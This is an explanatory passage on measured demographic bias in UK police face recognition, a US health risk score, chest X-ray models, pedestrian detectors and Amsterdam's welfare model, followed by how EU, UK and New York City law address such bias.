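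At 0.80, the rate for Black people was about 140 times the rate for white people. At 0.70 it was about four times as high, but the difference was 39 percentage points, up from 5. The ratio of 140 is also very uncertain. The standard error of the white rate equals the rate itself, which happens when all the false matches come from one person. Without that person, the ratio would have been infinite. The gap is well established (p < 0.001), though the rate for Black women was estimated from 60 people and could plausibly be between 5% and 15%.

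A false match harms the person in the database, who may become a suspect, rather than the person in the submitted picture. NPL therefore estimated who would be wrongly returned as the top candidate if the people police searched for had the same demographic mix as those they arrest. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women would be 9% of these candidates but are 1% of arrests, while White men would be 29% and are 69% of arrests. If police instead searched equally often for each group, Black women's share would be 37%, so the choice of whom to search for can matter more than the program's bias.

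These estimates do not apply to the real database, which probably holds many more photographs of white men than of Black women. That would raise the number of false matches among white men. The real database is also about 100 times as large as NPL's, so false positive rates at a given threshold are probably higher in use.

### The threshold that police raised and lowered again

Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the Home Office and the National Police Chiefs' Council have refused to disclose the threshold police use. According to the Home Office's summary, the program at the police's setting returned the right person in over 99% of searches when that person was in the gallery. In NPL's table, the rate is that high only at thresholds of about 0.80 or below. This suggests that police use a threshold in that range, where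 the gaps between groups are large.

Police chiefs learned of the bias from NPL's early results in September 2024. Their council ordered forces to use a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias, but reversed the order a month later because forces complained of getting fewer leads. According to council documents obtained by Wilding and Boffey, the higher threshold had cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. The council's lead for the database, quoted by the British Asian news site DESIblitz, defended the reversal as the best way to protect the public and said existing safeguards dealt with the bias.

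Three quarters of the searches that used to produce a possible match therefore stopped doing so. But on NPL's clear photographs, even a threshold of 0.90 lost only about 7% of the true matches. Either most of the leads that police lost were false, or real suspects in blurred security footage scored too low to pass. The case for going back to the old threshold is stronger if the second explanation is right, but the published figures don't show which one is.

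At a high threshold, the program also misses some racial groups more often than others. At 0.90, it found 98% of the Asian people who were in the gallery, 91% of the white people and 87% of the Black people. A miss does little harm to a suspect, but police also use these searches to identify missing and dead people.

Ministers heard about the bias in October 2024, according to an answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Police*. The National Physical Laboratory delivered its final report in April 2025, but the Home Office did not publish an updated version until December 2025. A deputy head of the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it was disappointing nobody had told the regulator sooner.

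### Causes, replacement and inspection

NPL tested only the program's behaviour, so its results cannot show whether a gap in the training data caused the bias. The software's age more likely explains why police were still exposed to the bias. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* compares Cognitec's entries in NIST's tests and finds that the false match rate for West African women over 65, the worst-affected group, fell between 2018 and 2024. This improvement suggests that much of the bias was avoidable.

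The Home Office has bought a different program, MBSS, from the French company IDEMIA. According to a second Home Office *Summary* (2025), MBSS can be highly accurate at settings with no significant variation between groups. A spokesperson went further, claiming in The Guardian's *Home Office admits facial recognition tech issue with black and Asian subjects* (2025) that the new program "has no statistically significant bias". At a threshold of 0.85, the old program's false positives also showed no significant bias by NPL's standard, even though the rate was 1.2% for Black women and zero for white people. The choice of threshold could therefore bring bias back with the new program.

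Tests of live face recognition, which compares passers-by with a watchlist, also show that the threshold matters. ID Tech, a trade publication, reported that NPL found no significant differences between groups in a program called NeoFace at its default threshold of 0.60, but found a significant imbalance affecting Black people at 0.58 and below. Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm* reports no significant differences for another program at thresholds of 55 and 63. NPL also examined a threshold of 50, but the summary does not report the same result there. Essex Police paused its live deployments after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026).

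The police's main defence of the old program was that trained people check every match. The police inspectorate, HMICFRS, examined this in a report of November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), some investigators did not know that a match was only a lead and needed further enquiries. In a few cases, officers relied too heavily on a match and took inappropriate action. Some users submitted blurred pictures or pictures with several faces. The inspectors also found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

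*Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face comparison software, reports the inspectors' count of 291,341 police searches in the year to March 2026, 74% of which returned at least one possible match. That rate is far above the 14% recorded under the higher threshold, though the two figures may be based on different ways of counting matches.

The government had asked the inspectors to examine whether the bias had affected anyone. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, but Wilding and Boffey note that nobody knew how many people police had questioned because of a false match. Human review is a weak safeguard against false matches, since the wrongly matched person looks like the person in the picture.

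### A health score that predicted cost

American hospitals and insurers use risk scores to choose patients for programmes that give extra help with long-term illness, such as more contact with nurses. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied a widely used commercial score at a large teaching hospital. They had the scores, costs and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, so they could compare each patient's score with how ill the patient was.

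Patients in the top 3% of scores qualified for the programme automatically. At that threshold, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. If equally ill patients had been equally likely to qualify, the Black share of qualifying patients would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The cause was a biased label, the patient's future medical costs. The score predicted these costs about equally well for Black and white patients. But Black patients' care cost about $1,800 less a year than that of white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because Black patients had less access to care. An auditor who compared predicted costs with actual costs would have found almost no racial bias. Checking whether race was an input would not have revealed the bias either, because the score did not use race.

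The researchers tested this explanation by training new models on the same patients and inputs but with different labels. Black patients made up 14.1% of those with the top 3% of scores when the model predicted costs, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. This is unusually direct evidence about a cause, because only the label changed.

The company that made the score repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. It then worked with the researchers to try a label that combined cost with health. Black patients had had more chronic conditions than white patients with the same score, and the new label reduced this gap by 84%. The new label may still be somewhat biased, since people who rarely see a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses.

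### Missed disease on chest X-rays

If a hospital used a model to decide which chest X-rays a doctor should examine first, the most dangerous mistake would be to call a sick patient healthy. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained networks on three large public collections of American X-rays, and on a combination of them. They then compared the share of sick patients in different groups whom a network labelled "no finding".

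This share was higher for women, for patients under 20, for Black and Hispanic patients, and for patients insured by Medicaid, the American public programme for people with low incomes. It was often higher still for patients who belonged to two of these groups, such as Hispanic women. The same groups tended to have fewer false alarms. If their labels had only contained more random mistakes, we would expect the networks to make more errors of both kinds.

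Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) gave another possible explanation for this pattern in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis by machine learning algorithms*. When a model gives one group lower scores on average, using the same threshold for every group will produce more missed cases and fewer false alarms in that group. The lower scores may reflect a real difference in how common disease is, in which case a gap may appear even if the model separates sick from healthy patients equally well in every group. Bernhardt and colleagues also noted that the labels in both the training and test data came from doctors' reports, which may themselves be biased. If doctors overlook disease in one group more often, a test that treats their reports as correct will understate how much the model misses.

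Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, asked the same question about foundation models. These models learn from large collections of X-rays and written reports, and can look for a disease without being separately trained on labelled examples of it. The researchers tested the models on five datasets from several countries and compared them with certified radiologists. The models missed disease in disadvantaged groups more often than the radiologists did, and Black women were among the worst affected.

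The comparison with radiologists makes it less likely that these groups' X-rays are simply harder to read, because the radiologists should then have had trouble with them too. It does not show where the bias arises, though training on far more data evidently had not removed it. Askari and Golnari's 2026 experiments, described earlier, also showed gaps, most clearly between age groups.

Nobody has established how many patients such models have harmed. The networks in the 2021 study were research models, and a hospital might use a different threshold or have a doctor read every scan. A hospital considering such a model can reduce the uncertainty by testing it on its own patients, with diagnoses confirmed by something other than the original X-ray report.

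### Pedestrian detection

Self-driving cars and automatic braking systems need to detect people in camera images. In *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019) tested research detectors on photographs taken from cars in the United States, using pedestrians whom annotators had sorted by skin tone. The detectors were about 5 percentage points less accurate on darker-skinned people. Neither the time of day nor partly hidden bodies fully explained the difference. Giving more weight to darker-skinned pedestrians in training reduced it, which fits a coverage gap, since the training photographs contained many more lighter-skinned people.

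Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran a larger test of eight research detectors. They labelled 8,311 street photographs with the age of 20,115 pedestrians, the gender of 16,070 and the skin tone of 3,513. The first version of their paper, *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, reported that the detectors' detection rate was 19.67 percentage points higher for adults than for children, and 7.52 points higher for lighter-skinned people than for darker-skinned people. News reports focused mostly on skin tone.

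The later version, retitled *Bias Behind the Wheel*, has different main findings. The gap between children and adults is now 20.14 points. The summary no longer includes the 7.52-point gap for skin tone, and instead reports a significant gender bias at night. The evidence about age was always stronger than the evidence about skin tone, because the gap was more than twice as large and there were nearly six times as many age labels.

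The cause of the age gap is unknown. Children are smaller, so they take up fewer pixels and parked cars can hide them more easily. They may also be rare in the training photographs. Comparing children with adults who appear the same size in the picture would help to separate these explanations. For skin tone, the FHIBE results suggest that partly hidden bodies can create a gap or reverse it.

These tests cannot show how often any particular car fails to detect a child. Carmakers use their own detectors, which outsiders seldom get to test, and many self-driving cars also measure distances with lasers. A company could run the same comparison on its complete system and publish the results.

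### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam built a model, Smart Check, to flag welfare applications that might contain errors or fraud, so that officials could investigate before paying. Guo, Geiger and Braun (2025), in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI*, reconstructed the project from documents and data the city released. The city had tried hard to avoid the failures of earlier Dutch systems, which had led to false accusations of fraud against many families. It consulted outside experts and a council of welfare recipients, and chose a readable additive model, similar to the one Caruana and colleagues used for pneumonia. The model had 15 inputs, and the city left out sex and nationality.

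The developers trained Smart Check on about 3,400 past investigations and compared how often it wrongly flagged people from different groups. The first version wrongly flagged applicants with a non-Western nationality more often than others, although nationality was not an input. The developers then changed how much weight each group's cases had in training, which largely removed the bias on the historical data.

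In 2023 the city tried the corrected Smart Check model on about 1,600 new applications over three months. The model was biased again, but this time it more often wrongly flagged Dutch citizens and women. It also did no better than the city's caseworkers at choosing which applications to investigate. The city ended the project that November.

The pilot did not show why the bias had changed. It may have changed because Smart Check had learned only from people officials had already chosen to investigate, whereas the pilot covered ordinary applicants. The mix of applicants may also have changed, or the correction may have fitted chance patterns in a small dataset. The pilot included only 1,600 applications, of which the model flagged a minority, so chance could also explain some of the difference between groups in the pilot.

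Amsterdam's careful work before the pilot could not show how the model would treat new applicants, but the pilot gave the city a reason to stop before using Smart Check in routine decisions. If the city had checked only for bias against people with foreign nationalities, the group it had set out to protect, it would probably have judged the correction a success.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for the data and the performance of "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, welfare and policing. Article 10 requires developers to use training and test data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors, and to check the data for possible biases and gaps. In some circumstances they may process sensitive information, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias. A developer could follow these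 data rules and still produce a biased model, for the reasons in earlier sections.

Other articles concern behaviour. Article 15 requires a suitable level of accuracy throughout a system's life. Developers must state the accuracy and how they measured it, but the article does not require a separate figure for each group. Under Article 13, the instructions for a system must describe, "when appropriate", how well it performs for the particular groups of people on whom it will be used. The Act sets no maximum gap between groups. It also does not specify which measures should be equal across groups, and Chouldechova showed that they cannot all be equal.

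These duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most uses, but amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028. These articles mostly do not cover cars because cars have their own approval rules.

In the United Kingdom, public bodies have a general duty to consider how their actions affect equality. In *Bridges* (2020), a case about live face recognition in South Wales, the Court of Appeal ruled that the police had breached this duty because they had never tried to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The court did not accept the manufacturer's secrecy about its training data as an excuse, so the duty covers a model's behaviour even when nobody outside the company can inspect the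 data. The duty does not specify a test, and it did not stop police from returning to a threshold that they knew produced biased results.

HMICFRS found in November 2026 that no comprehensive law governs police face recognition. The government had promised one a week earlier, in the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026). It plans specific powers and duties for the police, and an independent body that can monitor compliance and enforce standards.

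New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, looks only at behaviour. An employer may not use an automated tool to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates

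impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most often selected group

If a tool selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.8. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The audit must cover sex, race and combinations of the two, but not age or disability. The auditor does not need the training data. The audit does not measure whether the tool selected the right people, so a tool that chose equal shares of men and women could pass over the best-qualified women and still have a perfect ratio. The law does not set a minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool.

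Few employers have published bias audits of their hiring tools under New York City's Local Law 144. For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. This does not prove that the other employers broke the law, because the law covers only tools that replace human judgement or largely determine the decision, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An employer with poor audit results may also find it safer to claim that the law does not apply than to publish them.

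The city did little to check these claims. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement. The city's consumer protection department had received two complaints in two years. It had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations.
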